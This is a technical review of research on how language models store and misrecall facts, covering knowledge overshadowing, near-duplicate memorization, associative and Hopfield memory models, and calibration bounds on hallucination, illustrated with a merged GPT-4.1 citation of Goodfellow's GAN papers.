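Frequency explains much of the variation in these tests, but not why a model would get a very famous work wrong. Niimi found such an error when GPT-4.1 listed recent papers on generative adversarial networks, a method in which two neural networks train against each other to produce realistic images or other data. Ian Goodfellow is the lead author of two well-known papers with almost the same title: "Generative adversarial nets", from the 2014 NeurIPS conference, and "Generative adversarial networks", a 2020 article in *Communications of the ACM* that had 19,612 citations. GPT-4.1 combined features of both in a reference to a paper that doesn't exist.

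| Field | GPT-4.1's reference | Likely source |
|---|---|---|
| Authors | Goodfellow and six others | Both papers, with Aaron Courville missing |
| Title, first part | "Generative Adversarial Nets" | The 2014 paper |
| Title, second part | "A Review and New Perspectives" | A survey paper |
| Journal | *Communications of the ACM* | The 2020 article |
| Year | 2023 | Probably the example in the prompt |
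| Volume | 66 | Fits 2023, since volume 63 appeared in 2020 |
| Issue and pages | 2, 84–96 | Unknown |

Niimi treats the second part of the title as typical survey wording. It is also the exact subtitle of "Representation Learning: A Review and New Perspectives", a well-known 2013 paper by Yoshua Bengio, Courville and Pascal Vincent. Bengio and Courville also co-wrote the adversarial-networks papers, so the phrase may have come from a third record that shares authors with the other two.

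Niimi calls this interference and distinguishes it from errors that occur because the model has seen a component too rarely. If rarity is the cause, errors should become less common as the target appears more often in training text, and the wrong values should be generic or invented. If resemblance is the cause, the wrong values should come from a particular neighbour, and they can persist even when the target is common. More text about the neighbour could make the errors worse. The two causes can also combine, so a rarely mentioned paper that closely resembles a famous one is probably the most vulnerable.

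Only some of the errors in this reference suggest that the model merged similar papers. The title and the journal are the best evidence, but this is only one reference. The year probably came from the prompt, and the volume follows from the year. The request for recent papers may also have led the model to present a famous older work as new. A stronger test would compare papers with similar citation counts, some that closely resemble other papers and some that don't, and check whether the wrong values match those of the similar papers.

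Even that wouldn't show whether GPT-4.1's weights hold one blurred record of the two Goodfellow papers or two accurate records that the request activated together. Niimi compares the merger to similar patterns blending in an associative memory, but presents this as an analogy, not a demonstrated mechanism.

Asking about each paper separately could settle some cases. If GPT-4.1 gave the correct title, volume and pages for both papers when given the journal and year, it must have stored both records, and the mix-up would have happened during retrieval. A wrong answer would be harder to interpret, because the model might have stored the record and failed to retrieve it again.

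## Training experiments with facts of known frequency

Researchers who train a model on invented facts can control how often each fact appears. Nobody outside OpenAI can change how often the two Goodfellow papers appeared in GPT-4.1's training data and then repeat Niimi's request. The researchers choose at random which facts to repeat, so the common facts aren't also older, more famous or easier to guess. If the model recalls the common facts better, frequency must be the cause. The training text also contains no mistakes, so a false answer can't be copied from it.

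### How a common condition hides a rare one

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Knowledge Overshadowing Causes Amalgamated Hallucination in Large Language Models*, studied prompts that contain several conditions, such as "female" and "AI scientist". By their definition, condition A overshadows condition B if

p(y | A, B) ≈ p(y | A)

where y is the model's answer. In other words, adding B to the prompt hardly changes the answer. When they asked the open model OLMo-7B for outstanding female AI scientists, its list included Yann LeCun and Yoshua Bengio, who are men.

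Overshadowing can turn two true statements into a false one. Suppose the training text states that A with B leads to C, and that A with D leads to E. If the first statement is much more common, a model that relies on A alone answers C to both prompts, and so asserts that A with D leads to C. Every part of this false statement comes from a true one, and in a composite fact the error appears as one part swapped for another.

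To measure the effect, Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned several models, which means they trained them further on a small set of new text. The text consisted of invented facts in question-and-answer form, such as the year of a made-up event. They then calculated:

relative error rate = p(C | A, D) / p(C | A, B)

The relative rate is how often the model gives the common answer to the rare prompt, where it is wrong, divided by how often it gives that answer to the common prompt, where it is right. If these are 36% and 80%, the relative rate is 45%. A model that responded the same way to both prompts would score 100%. Other wrong answers don't count, so a model can score low and still get the rare fact wrong.

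The table gives the rates for Llama-2-7B, an open model with 7 billion parameters.

| Common to rare statements | Event times | Event locations | Gender | Negation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10:1 | 45.7% | 51.2% | 57.8% | 72.7% |
| 25:1 | 50.4% | 59.4% | 60.3% | 76.8% |
| 50:1 | 58.8% | 67.8% | 63.2% | 81.5% |
| 100:1 | 70.5% | 74.4% | 68.2% | 83.0% |

The rate rose with the imbalance in all four tasks. It is less clear what the model confused. *The Law of Knowledge Overshadowing* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2025), a follow-up by much of the same team, includes a sample from the location task. Five statements place five unrelated events in Dubai, and a sixth places a toy company's move in Istanbul. The prompts have little in common except the question. A model that answers "Dubai" to the sixth is therefore guessing the most common answer to that kind of question, and need not have confused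 the company's move with any particular event.

A second test in the 2024 paper is closer to a confusion of similar records. Zhang and colleagues built prompts from random tokens, so that a common and a rare prompt shared one sequence and differed only in another. Llama-2-7B's relative error rate was 78.5% when the ratio of common to rare prompts was 10:1, and 100% when it was 100:1. Errors became more frequent when they lengthened only the shared sequence. This is direct evidence that resemblance, as well as imbalance, causes errors. Two papers whose titles differ by one word resemble each other in much the same way as these prompts.

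In an example with real references from the 2025 paper, Zhang and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 who wrote "Scaling Laws vs Model Architectures: How does Inductive Bias Influence Scaling". The model answered Kaplan, the lead author of a much better-known paper on scaling laws, instead of Yi Tay. This is only one example of a substituted author, and nobody knows how often each paper appears in DeepSeek's training text.

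### The log-linear law

In the 2025 paper, Zhang and colleagues trained models from scratch on random-token facts and fitted three formulas for the relative error rate R:

R(P) = α log(P / P₀)
R(L) = β log(L / L₀)
R(S) = γ log(S / S₀)

P is the relative popularity, the number of common statements for each rare one. L is the relative length, the length of the whole prompt divided by the length of its distinguishing part. S is the model's size. The other symbols are constants fitted to the data. In each formula, multiplying the quantity (P, L or S) by a given factor always adds the same number of percentage points to the error rate.

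In the 2024 figures for event times, the rate rose 24.8 points between 10:1 and 100:1. A straight line on a logarithmic scale between those two ratios would give 55.6% at 25:1 and 63.0% at 50:1, close to the observed rates of 50.4% and 58.8%. The same line passes 100% at roughly 1,500:1, so the law can't hold for very large imbalances. Training text could easily mention a famous paper more than 1,500 times as often as an obscure one.

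The researchers tested whether the law could predict errors. They used the lines fitted to random tokens to predict the error rates of models fine-tuned on ordinary sentences about topics such as times, locations and arithmetic. The predictions were off by an average of 8.0% of the actual rate, or 4 percentage points if the actual rate was 50%.

That is a good result for a transfer from meaningless tokens to English, but the test was limited because the sentences had the same artificial structure as the random tokens, with one rare statement set against a chosen number of common ones. Each sentence task had only ten rare statements at each ratio. The researchers also varied one quantity at a time, so they tested three separate lines rather than a joint formula. To apply the law to a commercial model, someone would have to know which facts compete with each other and how often each appears.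 Zhang and colleagues call measuring popularity in real text an open problem.

They attribute the law to over-generalisation, in which the model extends the common pattern to cases it doesn't fit. The best evidence is in the 2024 paper, where Zhang and colleagues increased weight decay, a training setting that usually helps a model to generalise, and errors rose. Both papers also derive a mathematical limit on the model's errors on the common statements, which tightens as these become more numerous. The derivation adds little, because this limit doesn't imply anything about errors on rare facts.

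### Relative and absolute frequency

A fact can be rare in absolute terms, because the training text seldom mentions it, or rare relative to a competing fact. Frequency studies of references do not distinguish the two kinds of rarity, but these experiments partly separate them. In the 2025 design, each set had one rare statement at every ratio, and only the number of common statements changed. The model saw the rare statement equally often in each pass through the data, but it made more errors when there were more common statements.

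In *Pierce the Mists, Greet the Sky*, Huang, Yan and colleagues (2025) kept the ratio fixed and measured the relative error rate after every pass. It often rose to nearly 100% early in training, stayed there for a while, then fell to 0%. More exposure to the rare fact therefore removed the error, even though the ratio had not changed.

Huang and colleagues' explanation is that training adjusts the weights to reduce the total loss, a measure of how badly the model predicts the text. At a ratio of 5:1, the rare statement accounts for about a sixth of the loss at first, so most of the adjustment improves predictions of the common statements. Once the model has learned those, the rare statement makes up most of the remaining loss, and further adjustments mostly improve predictions of it. The researchers also found that as errors fell, some attention heads (the units that make up an attention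 layer) began to focus on the distinguishing token.

Huang and colleagues found that models recovered faster at 100:1 than at 5:1, which seems to contradict the log-linear law. But the designs differ. Huang and colleagues kept the total amount of text fixed, so at a higher ratio the model had fewer rare facts to learn as exceptions. With 2.6 million tokens and six tokens per statement, there would be about 72,000 rare facts at 5:1 but only about 4,300 at 100:1.

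For references, this means that a paper's own citation count is only half of the relevant information. A model should recall a paper with 1,000 citations less reliably if a very similar paper has 100,000. Niimi's correlation between citations and accuracy couldn't show this, because it used only each paper's own count.

### Small training sets and ordinary pretraining

Most of the natural-language results come from fine-tuning, with 40 passes over fewer than 2,000 statements per task. Even the models Zhang and colleagues trained from scratch used a data set of at most about 20 million tokens. Commercial models train on trillions of tokens, much of that text only once or a few times. The recovery Huang and colleagues observed takes repeated passes, so it may never happen for a rare fact in ordinary pretraining. But ordinary text describes a fact in many ways and connects it with others, which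 could make the fact easier to learn.

Fine-tuning on new facts can also damage a model's recall of old ones. Zucchet and colleagues took a model that had learned the biographies of 64,000 invented people and trained it on new ones. Within a few hundred steps, it lost much of what it had learned about the original people and had learned almost nothing about the new ones. Mixing old biographies into the new text reduced the loss but didn't prevent the initial drop. When they fine-tuned a model on rare people it had already been trained on, accuracy on those people rose from about 50% to nearly 70%, without a similar collapse. A wrong answer after fine-tuning on new facts may therefore reflect overwriting rather than an imbalance in the original training text.

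### Why larger models can look worse

According to both overshadowing papers, larger models overshadow more. This seems to conflict with Smith and colleagues' finding that larger models recall references much better.

The evidence for the size effect is uneven. In the 2024 paper's random-token test, Zhang and colleagues compared five Pythia models, which differ mainly in size. The average relative error rate was between 77% and 79% for the four smaller models and 82% for the largest. At 100:1, the smallest model had a higher rate than the largest, 95.8% against 92.7%. The larger gaps come from comparing different families, such as Llama and Pythia, which also differ in what they had already learned. In the 2025 fine-tuning runs, the bigger models also received 16 times as many weight updates, one after every example instead of one after every 16 as with the Pythia and Phi models, so the comparison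 didn't isolate the effect of size.

Huang and colleagues found that larger Pythia models began to overshadow earlier in training and recovered sooner. A larger model could therefore look worse than a smaller one if researchers stopped training early, but better if they stopped later.

Even if larger models do overshadow more, they can still get more rare facts right, because the relative error rate leaves out other wrong answers to rare prompts. In a made-up example, a small model gets 60% of common prompts right. On rare prompts, it gives the common answer 30% of the time, the right answer 20% and something else 50%. Its relative error rate is 30/60, or 50%. A larger model gets every common prompt right, and on rare prompts it gives the common answer 60% of the time and the right answer 40%. Its relative error rate is higher, at 60%, but it gets rare facts right twice as often. A test of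 references counts all the errors, so the larger model would score higher.

### A warning signal and a repair

The definition of overshadowing suggests a way to detect it before the model answers. Zhang and colleagues remove one word of the prompt at a time and compare the next-token probabilities with and without it. If deleting "African" from a question about African researchers in machine learning leaves the likely answers almost unchanged, that word is probably being overshadowed. The 2024 version adds up this evidence across likely next tokens and adjusts for tokens that become likely only with the full prompt. If the total passes a threshold, the method predicts an error.

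The method's highest F1 score was 82%, for Llama-2-7B on random tokens at 100:1. F1 combines the share of alarms that are right with the share of errors that the method catches. On event times, three models scored between 42% and 63%.

Even the 82% is less impressive than it looks, because Llama's relative error rate in that setting was about 96%. If the test contained only rare prompts, a detector that flagged an error every time would have scored about 98%. The method does better with Phi-2, a smaller model with an error rate of about 48% in the same setting. Flagging an error every time would score about 65% there, and the method scored 81%. The signal seems to contain information about errors, but the F1 scores alone exaggerate how much.

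The repair uses the same comparison. For each likely next token, it subtracts the log probability without the ignored word from the log probability with the full prompt. Suppose "Bengio" has a probability of 0.30 with the word "African" in the prompt and 0.32 without it, while another name has 0.10 with it and 0.01 without it. The difference is slightly below zero for "Bengio" and 2.3 for the other name, so the model now picks the other name.

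This reduced Llama-2-7B's relative error rate on event times from 45.7% to 32.3% at 10:1 and from 70.5% to 52.4% at 100:1. Repeating the ignored condition in the prompt had much smaller and less consistent effects. Zhang and colleagues report that a revised version in the 2025 paper raised the share of exactly correct answers about event times from 41.4% to 65.0%.

The repair behind that gain changes no weights and adds no facts, and a model is unlikely to guess the invented year of an invented event, so many of the overshadowed answers must already have been in the weights. This fits a failure of retrieval better than a failure of storage. Some of the gain could come from elimination, because ruling out the common year leaves fewer candidates. The 2025 paper also reports gains on two public tests, but those tests include the right answer in the prompt, so they don't test recall from the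 weights.

### Storing a biography and answering questions about it

The overshadowing experiments vary how often a statement appears, while other work varies the form in which it appears. Allen-Zhu and Li (2023), in *Physics of Language Models*, trained small models on biographies of 100,000 invented people. Each biography had six sentences, giving a person's date of birth, birthplace, university, subject of study, employer and place of work. They then fine-tuned the models on questions about half of the people and tested them on the other half.

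| Biographies of each person in training | Correct answers about people in the test half |
|---|---|
| One, with the sentences in the standard order | 9.7% |
| One, with the sentences in a random order | 4.4% |
| One wording, in five random orders | 70% |
| Five wordings, in the standard order | 41% |
| Five wordings, each in a random order | 96.6% |

Repetition alone did almost nothing to help the model answer the questions. After 540 passes through a set with one biography per person, it could predict the first token of almost every attribute while reading the original text, but it still failed on the questions. A model with 682 million parameters also failed after 1,350 passes. The training settings were the same for the reworded and reordered biographies, so the difference in results came from the variety in the text.

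The researchers used probes, simple classifiers that read a property from a model's internal activations, to look for the reason. When each person had one biography in a fixed order, a probe could identify the employer only 2% of the time until just before the employer appeared. The model had tied the employer to the preceding text rather than to the person. In effect, it had learned that somebody born on this date who went to that university works at Meta. With five reworded and shuffled biographies per person, a probe could read nearly all six attributes as soon as the name appeared.

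In another version, some attributes always came in the same order, such as the university before the subject of study. The probe then identified the second attribute much more accurately once the first had appeared, even when the wording varied somewhat.

This could matter a lot for references, which list their fields in a fairly fixed order, with the volume after the journal and the pages after the volume. A model trained mostly on reference lists might link the page numbers closely to the text before them and only loosely to the paper. It could then complete a familiar reference perfectly but fail when a user gives the title and asks for the page numbers. One early error could also make every later field wrong. The direction of the question may matter too, since models often can't reverse a fact they learned in one order. Allen-Zhu and Li didn't test references, so this is a prediction.

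They did find that varied descriptions of some people improve recall of others. They added 100,000 "celebrities", each with five varied biographies, and left the single biographies of the original people unchanged. Accuracy on the original people rose from 4.4% to 86.8%, and from 10.0% to 76.3% with more natural biographies written by a language model. A model may thus be able to answer questions about a rare fact because it has seen similar facts described in many ways. A count of how often the rare fact appears wouldn't predict this.

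### Learning the typical values first

Zucchet and colleagues found that their models learned how common each value was before they learned which value belonged to which person. To measure when this change happened, the researchers compared a 44-million-parameter model's score with a "no knowledge" baseline, the best possible score without information about individuals. The model reached the baseline quickly and then stayed there for a long time. The length of this plateau grew almost in proportion to the number of people.

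During the plateau, the model builds the attention patterns that let it use a person's name to predict the next attribute. To test this, Zucchet and colleagues trained a new model but replaced its attention patterns with those of a model that had already passed the plateau, and the new model learned without a plateau.

A model whose training stops on the plateau therefore writes plausible components that are nearly always wrong. The data had 800 possible birthplaces, 200 universities and 100 subjects, so the model would name the right birthplace about once in 800 attempts. In a reference, the equivalent would be a real conference, a recent year and a common surname.

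A model leaves this stage for some people before others. In one run, the population had 8,000 celebrities and 120,000 other people, and each celebrity appeared eight times as often. By the end, the model was right about the celebrities but was right about the others only half the time or so. Based on the training settings, each celebrity would have appeared in about 89 biographies and everyone else in about 11. A model can therefore recall common records while still guessing at many components of rare ones.

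Repeating some people more often than others also shortened the plateau, presumably because the model could build its attention patterns on the frequent people and then reuse those patterns for everyone, but it slowed the learning of the rarest people. Training on a small group first and the whole population later captured much of the advantage of both uneven and even repetition.

The model's errors change after the plateau. When Zucchet and colleagues asked about people who had never appeared in training, the model did worse than the baseline. It put too much probability on particular wrong values, whereas earlier it had spread probability over typical ones. The wrong values may come from people with similar names, which would make them substitutions. The researchers leave open which people in the training data influence such answers.

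### Memory built from near-duplicates

Training text contains many near-identical passages. References are one example, because the same paper appears in many citation styles and occasionally with errors. Shilov, Meeus and de Montjoye (2024), in *Mosaic Memory*, examined whether near-copies of a passage help a model memorize it. They wrote 100 artificial passages of about 100 tokens, inserted each one ten times into a book, and fine-tuned a 1.3-billion-parameter model on the books. They then tested how well the model's predictions distinguished these passages from new ones. They report the AUC, which is the chance that the test ranks a random passage from training above a random new one, and is 0.5 for guessing.

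| What the model saw | AUC |
|---|---|
| The passage once | 0.59 |
| Ten versions, with 32 tokens replaced in all but the original | 0.68 |
| Ten versions, with 4 tokens replaced in all but the original | 0.87 |
| Ten exact copies | 0.90 |

Near-copies were almost as effective as exact copies, and they are common. Shilov and colleagues found that in the Pile, a widely used training collection, almost 30% of duplicated passages had at least one version with four or fewer tokens changed. Counting only exact repetitions can therefore understate how often a model has in effect seen a passage.

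The test measures how familiar a whole passage is, not whether the model gets a particular token right. But it suggests how a model might merge two references. Text about the two Goodfellow papers would strengthen the model's memory of the words they share, but would give conflicting evidence about the venue, year and pages. The model would then be most reliable about the details the papers have in common. Shilov and colleagues' experiment can't confirm this, because they replaced tokens at random positions and didn't check which version the model would reproduce.

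### What invented facts leave out

Invented people are simpler than real records. Each person has a unique name and one value per attribute, chosen from a fixed list, so no attribute resembles an author list with eight names. In Allen-Zhu and Li's biographies, every attribute except the place of work is independent of the others, whereas in a real reference the volume follows from the journal and year, and the authors usually work on the paper's topic.

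In *When Bias Pretends to Be Truth*, Wang, Dong and colleagues (2025) trained models on biographies in which a surname determined an attribute with probability ρ and the attribute was otherwise random. As ρ increased, models recalled facts about people in the training data less accurately, and more often answered questions about people who weren't in it instead of declining to answer. Models with 1 billion parameters were no less affected than models with 100 million. Standard methods for detecting false answers also worked much less well, because the models had high confidence in answers that fitted the surname. This resembles overshadowing, with the surname as the common condition and the full name as the rare one.

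They looked for the same effect in GPT-5 and three other models, using questions with short factual answers. For each question, they divided the number of Wikipedia articles that mention both the question's entities and the model's answer by the number that mention either. When this overlap was larger, the models gave more consistent answers and reported higher confidence, even when they were wrong. Overlap is only a proxy for what the models learned in training, so this part of the study shows an association, not a cause.

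The scoring in the biography experiments also doesn't show how common near misses are. Allen-Zhu and Li, Zucchet and colleagues, and Wang and colleagues all average accuracy over separate attributes. An accuracy of 50% could mean that the model knows half of the people completely and the rest not at all, with no near misses. It could also mean that each of the six attributes is right or wrong independently. Then about 1.6% of biographies would be fully right, 1.6% fully wrong, and 97% near misses. Counting the correct attributes for each person would show which case is closer to the truth.

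## Theories of storage, interference and unavoidable error

The training experiments show that a common fact can displace a rare one, especially when the two look alike. Some theorists study such errors by modeling how weights store facts and how the stored facts interfere with one another. Others calculate how often any model that predicts text well must produce falsehoods, regardless of how its weights store facts.

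### Facts as sums of products

An associative memory returns one item when it receives another, such as a journal when it receives a paper. In the simplest kind, every paper x has a vector eₓ, its key, and every journal has a vector u, its value. Each vector has length 1 and contains d numbers. To store a pair, the memory multiplies every number in the value by every number in the key and adds the resulting d-by-d table to a running total W:

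W = Σ u(x) eₓᵀ

Here u(x) is the vector of the right journal for paper x. To recall the journal, the memory multiplies W by the paper's key and picks the journal whose vector best matches the result.

Each stored paper contributes to the result in proportion to the overlap between its key and the query's key. The overlap is 1 for identical keys and 0 for perpendicular ones. If all the keys were perpendicular, only the right paper would contribute, but d dimensions allow only d perpendicular keys. Random keys are nearly perpendicular, so the memory can hold many more than d of them, but each wrong paper then adds a little noise to the result. This trade-off underlies Smith and colleagues' signal-to-noise inequality.

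In *Understanding Factual Recall in Transformers via Associative Memories*, Nichani, Lee and Bietti (2024) prove that a memory with random d-dimensional keys and values can store about d² pairs, ignoring logarithmic factors. With 1,000 dimensions, that is closer to a million pairs than to a thousand. The matrix W contains d² numbers, so capacity grows roughly in proportion to the number of parameters. They also prove similar results for MLPs and one-layer transformers, and the small models they trained matched the predicted scaling.

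The result for W assumes that no two keys share an answer. This assumption fails for references because thousands of papers share a year. The capacity could then fall to about d. The theorem for a transformer with an MLP allows shared answers, but it assumes the MLP has at least about as many neurons as there are facts with the same answer.

### When a famous neighbour wins

A fact that training text repeats often should leave a stronger trace. *A Tale of Tails* (2024) uses a version of this memory in which every pair has its own weight. The following illustration uses made-up numbers. A rare paper has strength 1, a famous paper has strength 3, and their keys overlap by 0.5. The papers appeared in the same year but at different venues. A query with the rare paper's key gives these scores:

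| Possible answer | From the rare paper | From the famous paper | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| The rare paper's venue | 1 × 1 = 1 | 0 | 1 |
| The famous paper's venue | 0 | 3 × 0.5 = 1.5 | 1.5 |
| The year they share | 1 × 1 = 1 | 3 × 0.5 = 1.5 | 2.5 |

The output is a near miss because it has the famous paper's venue but the right year, which both papers support. The reverse error doesn't occur because a query with the famous paper's key gives that paper's venue a score of 3 and the other venue only 0.5.

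A wrong venue can also win without a famous neighbour. Suppose three papers of strength 1 each overlap with the target by 0.4 and share a venue. Together they give that venue 1.2, which again beats the correct venue's 1, though no single record causes the error. Interference from many records can therefore produce a typical value, so such an answer doesn't prove that the model guessed without retrieving anything.

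The plain sum exaggerates the problem. It produces the famous venue instead of the correct one whenever the ratio of strengths times the overlap exceeds 1. At a ratio of 100, an overlap just above 0.01 would be enough, and random keys in 10,000 dimensions typically overlap by about that much. If strength grew in direct proportion to repetition, details of famous papers would intrude on almost every recall.

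Training can prevent this. Unless the two keys point in the same direction, some other W gives the right venue for both papers, and training can move towards it as long as the rare paper keeps causing errors. Nichani and colleagues point out that a single training step can produce the plain sum. Longer training can correct it, which fits Huang and colleagues' finding that overshadowing disappeared after enough passes through the data. Interference should therefore most affect records that a model has been trained on only a few times.

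### Merged patterns in Hopfield networks

The idea that similar memories merge comes from an older model, described in *Neural networks and physical systems with emergent collective computational abilities* (Hopfield, 1982). This network recovers a whole memory from any large enough part of it, much as a user might hope to get a full reference from a title.

Each unit in the network has the value +1 or −1, and a memory is a pattern across all the units. Storing a pattern raises the connection strength between units with the same value and lowers it between units with different values. To recall a memory, the network starts from a partial or noisy pattern, and each unit repeatedly takes the sign of its total input. These changes lower a quantity called the energy until the network settles in a stable state.

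Some of the stable states are patterns that nobody stored. Hopfield, Feinstein and Palmer (1983) give an example with 16 units in *‘Unlearning’ has a stabilizing effect in collective memories*, and liken it to memories of names and colours.

| Pattern | First eight units | Last eight units |
|---|---|---|
| Memory 1 | Walter | White |
| Memory 2 | Walter | Black |
| Memory 3 | Harold | Grey |
| False memory | Walter | Grey |

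Each of the three stored memories matches half of the false one, so they all pull on it equally. On the name units, two memories pull towards Walter and one towards Harold. On the colour units, white and black are exact opposites and cancel out, leaving only the pull towards grey. The false memory becomes more stable if the patterns for Walter and Harold resemble each other.

GPT-4.1's merged Goodfellow reference also combines parts of several records, so Niimi draws an analogy with Hopfield networks, citing research that reinterprets attention as a modern form of Hopfield network. However, attention retrieves information from the text in the model's context, and Niimi's prompt contained no references to merge, so the comparison is weak evidence about records in the weights.

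The two kinds of memory also produce different errors. A Hopfield network can settle on a blend that matches no stored item, while the memory that Nichani and colleagues analyse must choose from a fixed list of answers. When a language model names a real journal but the wrong one, the error is consistent with choosing from a fixed list. A blended title is consistent with either kind of memory, because the model writes a title one token at a time and can switch from one record to another partway through.

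Even Hopfield networks can merge memories in different ways. In *Memorisation and forgetting in a learning Hopfield neural network* (2025), a network was repeatedly shown six patterns and lost its separate memory of one, which merged with a blend of three others. *Prototype Analysis in Hopfield Networks with Hebbian Learning* (2024) describes groups of similar memories collapsing into a single strong state. But in the example with Walter and Harold, all three original memories remain stable alongside the false one. *Dense Associative Memory with Epanechnikov Energy* (2025) likens false states that coexist with the original memories to hallucinations, because the system can still produce the correct fact in other settings. The analogy with Hopfield networks therefore doesn't settle whether GPT-4.1 has blurred the two Goodfellow records in storage.

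Newer networks can also produce false memories. Pham (2026), in *Memorization and Generalization in Generative Models*, trained image generators on data sets of increasing size. With few training images, the generators copied them. Once the training set outgrew a generator's capacity, the generator began to repeat certain images that matched no training image. These became rarer as the generator learned to make varied new images. Learning to produce new outputs is unlikely to help with references, because a plausible new page range is still wrong.

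### Subject vectors that contain their attributes

Nichani and colleagues' storage theorems use random vectors that stay fixed during training. Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2026), in *Geometric Factual Recall in Transformers*, let the model learn its vectors and found a different way of storing facts. They trained one-layer transformers on random facts about 4,096 subjects, each with up to 16 relations (types of attribute, such as birthplace or occupation).

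In the trained models, a subject's vector was roughly a superposition, or sum, of vectors for its attributes. The MLP then extracted the requested attribute. For example, a paper's vector would combine vectors for its journal, year and first author, and the word "journal" in the question would determine which one the MLP extracted.

Ravfogel and colleagues prove that d = O(R log N) dimensions are enough for N subjects with R relations each. This bound grows linearly with the number of relations but only logarithmically with the number of subjects, so squaring the number of subjects doubles it. Total storage still grows with the number of facts, because every subject needs its own vector.

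They checked the mechanism in three ways:

- A simple linear map for each relation could read the right attribute from the subject's vector almost perfectly, provided the vectors had enough dimensions.
- When they altered the part of the vector that encoded one attribute, the model's answer about that attribute changed to match, while its answers about the others stayed largely the same.
- They froze the MLP, made up new facts and wrote them into the subject vectors. The model answered many questions about the new facts correctly without further training, so the MLP must work as a general selector and not as a list of particular facts.

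The last two tests are causal interventions and give good evidence for this mechanism in small models. For five pretrained language models, the only evidence is that similar maps can recover attributes from the activations.

The theory also predicts that when the vectors have too few dimensions, the attributes of a subject share space and become hard to separate. Ravfogel and colleagues trained models with 24, 32 and 48 dimensions on 16 relations and classified every error.

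| Type of error | Share of errors | Share expected by chance |
|---|---|---|
| Right subject, wrong relation | 78–84% | 0.37% |
| Right relation, similar subject | About 3% | 0.24% |
| An attribute with a vector close to the right one | About 3% | 0.24% |

Together, these predicted types accounted for 84–89% of the errors. With 48 dimensions, the model answered 59% of the questions correctly. When it was wrong, the right answer typically ranked third out of 4,096. In models with fixed random vectors and similar accuracy, only 39% of errors had the right subject and the wrong relation, so the high share of such errors depends on how the model stores its facts.

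### Why a wrong journal is still a journal

The common swap in references is the right relation with another subject, which was rare in the experiment. Three of the four faulty references that Niimi prints beside the true records have the wrong venue. GPT-4.1 gave the real venues *Transactions of the Association for Computational Linguistics*, NeurIPS and *Neural Networks* instead. If references failed in the same way as the facts in the experiment, a model would often give a paper's year or author when it needed the journal. Ravfogel and colleagues compare their errors to a model confusing one capital city with another, but that example also fits the rare types better than the dominant one.

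The likely reason is that the attributes in a reference are of different types, such as journals and years. In the experiment, every relation drew its answers from the same pool, so any answer could have been right for any relation. But a model that has recognised a request for a journal can rule out "2010", even if the year is prominent in the paper's vector. Ravfogel and colleagues list typing among the features of real data that their experiment leaves out.

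Nichani and colleagues assume the opposite, that each relation has its own set of answers. They prove that a simplified transformer then goes through a stage in which it uses the relation but ignores the subject. For example, when asked for the capital of France, it names the capital of a random country. The proof requires many subjects, at least 128 for the sizes they tested, but the stage also appeared in their experiment with only 16.

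Typing can therefore explain why the wrong value is still a journal, but not why it comes from a similar paper. For that, similar papers would need overlapping vectors. Ravfogel and colleagues' random facts mostly rule out such overlap, because no two subjects share an answer to the same question, but real papers often share authors, venues and years. If a paper's vector were an equally weighted sum of four perpendicular attribute vectors, two papers with two attributes in common would overlap by 0.5, as in the illustration above. Training models on typed, partly shared attributes would show whether the common error changes as this account predicts.

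Typing also predicts that a model should still mix up fields of the same type within one record. Niimi's four references provide a very small test of this. GPT-4.1 listed Noam Shazeer as the first author of "Switch Transformers", but he was the last of three. It listed Sebastian Riedel last on the retrieval-augmented generation paper, but he was second to last of twelve. In both cases, the model may have matched the author to the right paper but put him in the wrong position.

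However, none of the wrong volume, issue or page numbers in the four references matches another number in the same true record. Rao and Callison-Burch also found that models that gave every surname nearly always put them in order, though those models had access to search. Typing is therefore a plausible explanation, but it has not yet been properly tested.

### Errors that follow from prediction

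In *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, Kalai and Vempala (2023) set aside how models store facts and consider arbitrary facts, such as a stranger's birthday. No pattern reveals such a fact, so a model can't work it out if the training text omits it.

A method that goes back to Alan Turing estimates how many of these facts are missing. The chance that the next fact will be new is roughly the share of examples so far that appeared exactly once. If 200 of 1,000 statements about birthdays appear only once, about 20% of future statements should be about birthdays missing from the training text.

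A calibrated model, whose probabilities match how often things really occur, must reserve about 20% of its probability for birthdays that aren't in its training text. But it can't tell which new statements are true, and 364 of the 365 possible dates for each person are wrong, so nearly all of that 20% goes to false statements. This happens even if the training text contains no errors.

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, extend the argument to models that answer questions and can reply "I don't know". They also show that producing true statements is at least as hard as telling true ones from false ones. For arbitrary facts, with at least 99% probability:

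error rate ≥ s − 2/E − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

Here s is the share of the N training examples whose question appears exactly once, apart from examples that answer "I don't know". E is the smallest number of plausible wrong answers to any question, and δ measures how far the model is from being calibrated.

For birthdays, E is 364. With s at 20% and 100 million examples, the two middle terms subtract about 0.5 and 1.5 percentage points, so the error rate is at least 18% minus δ. With a million examples, the bound drops below 8%. With 10,000, the bound is negative, so it rules out no error rate. Kalai and colleagues also prove that a calibrated model can achieve an error rate close to s, so for large data sets the bound is nearly as strong as possible.

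The unavoidable errors in this bound concern facts missing from the training data. The facts that appear once serve only to estimate how many are missing. The bound doesn't imply that a model gets the facts it saw once wrong, since it could memorize all of them.

The rate s is also a share of examples, not of people. Suppose 900 of 1,000 statements give one celebrity's birthday, and the other 100 each concern a different person. Then s is 10%, even though 99% of the people appear only once. The theorem assumes that users ask about people as often as the training text mentions them, so someone who asks mainly about obscure people should expect more errors.

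### Why models guess instead of leaving a blank

The bound applies to base models, which are trained only to predict text. It doesn't make hallucination inevitable. Kalai and colleagues point out that a program could answer questions from a fixed list, do arithmetic with a calculator, reply "I don't know" to everything else, and never hallucinate.

"Why Language Models Hallucinate" argues that models keep guessing largely because of how they are graded. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks it examines give no credit for "I don't know". If a right answer earns one point and anything else earns nothing, a model with a 10% chance of being right earns an average of 0.1 points by guessing and none by abstaining. Developers who optimize for such scores therefore encourage guessing.

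Kalai and colleagues propose stating a confidence threshold t in each question and deducting t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer. At a threshold of 75%, the penalty is 3 points (they give it as 2, which doesn't match their formula). A guess with a 10% chance of being right would then score 0.1 × 1 − 0.9 × 3 = −2.6 points on average, so abstaining would be better.

The argument also applies to the fields of a reference. If a test gives credit only for a completely correct reference, a model that can produce every field correctly except the pages can score only by guessing the pages. Scoring each field separately removes the incentive to guess only if a blank scores higher than a wrong value.

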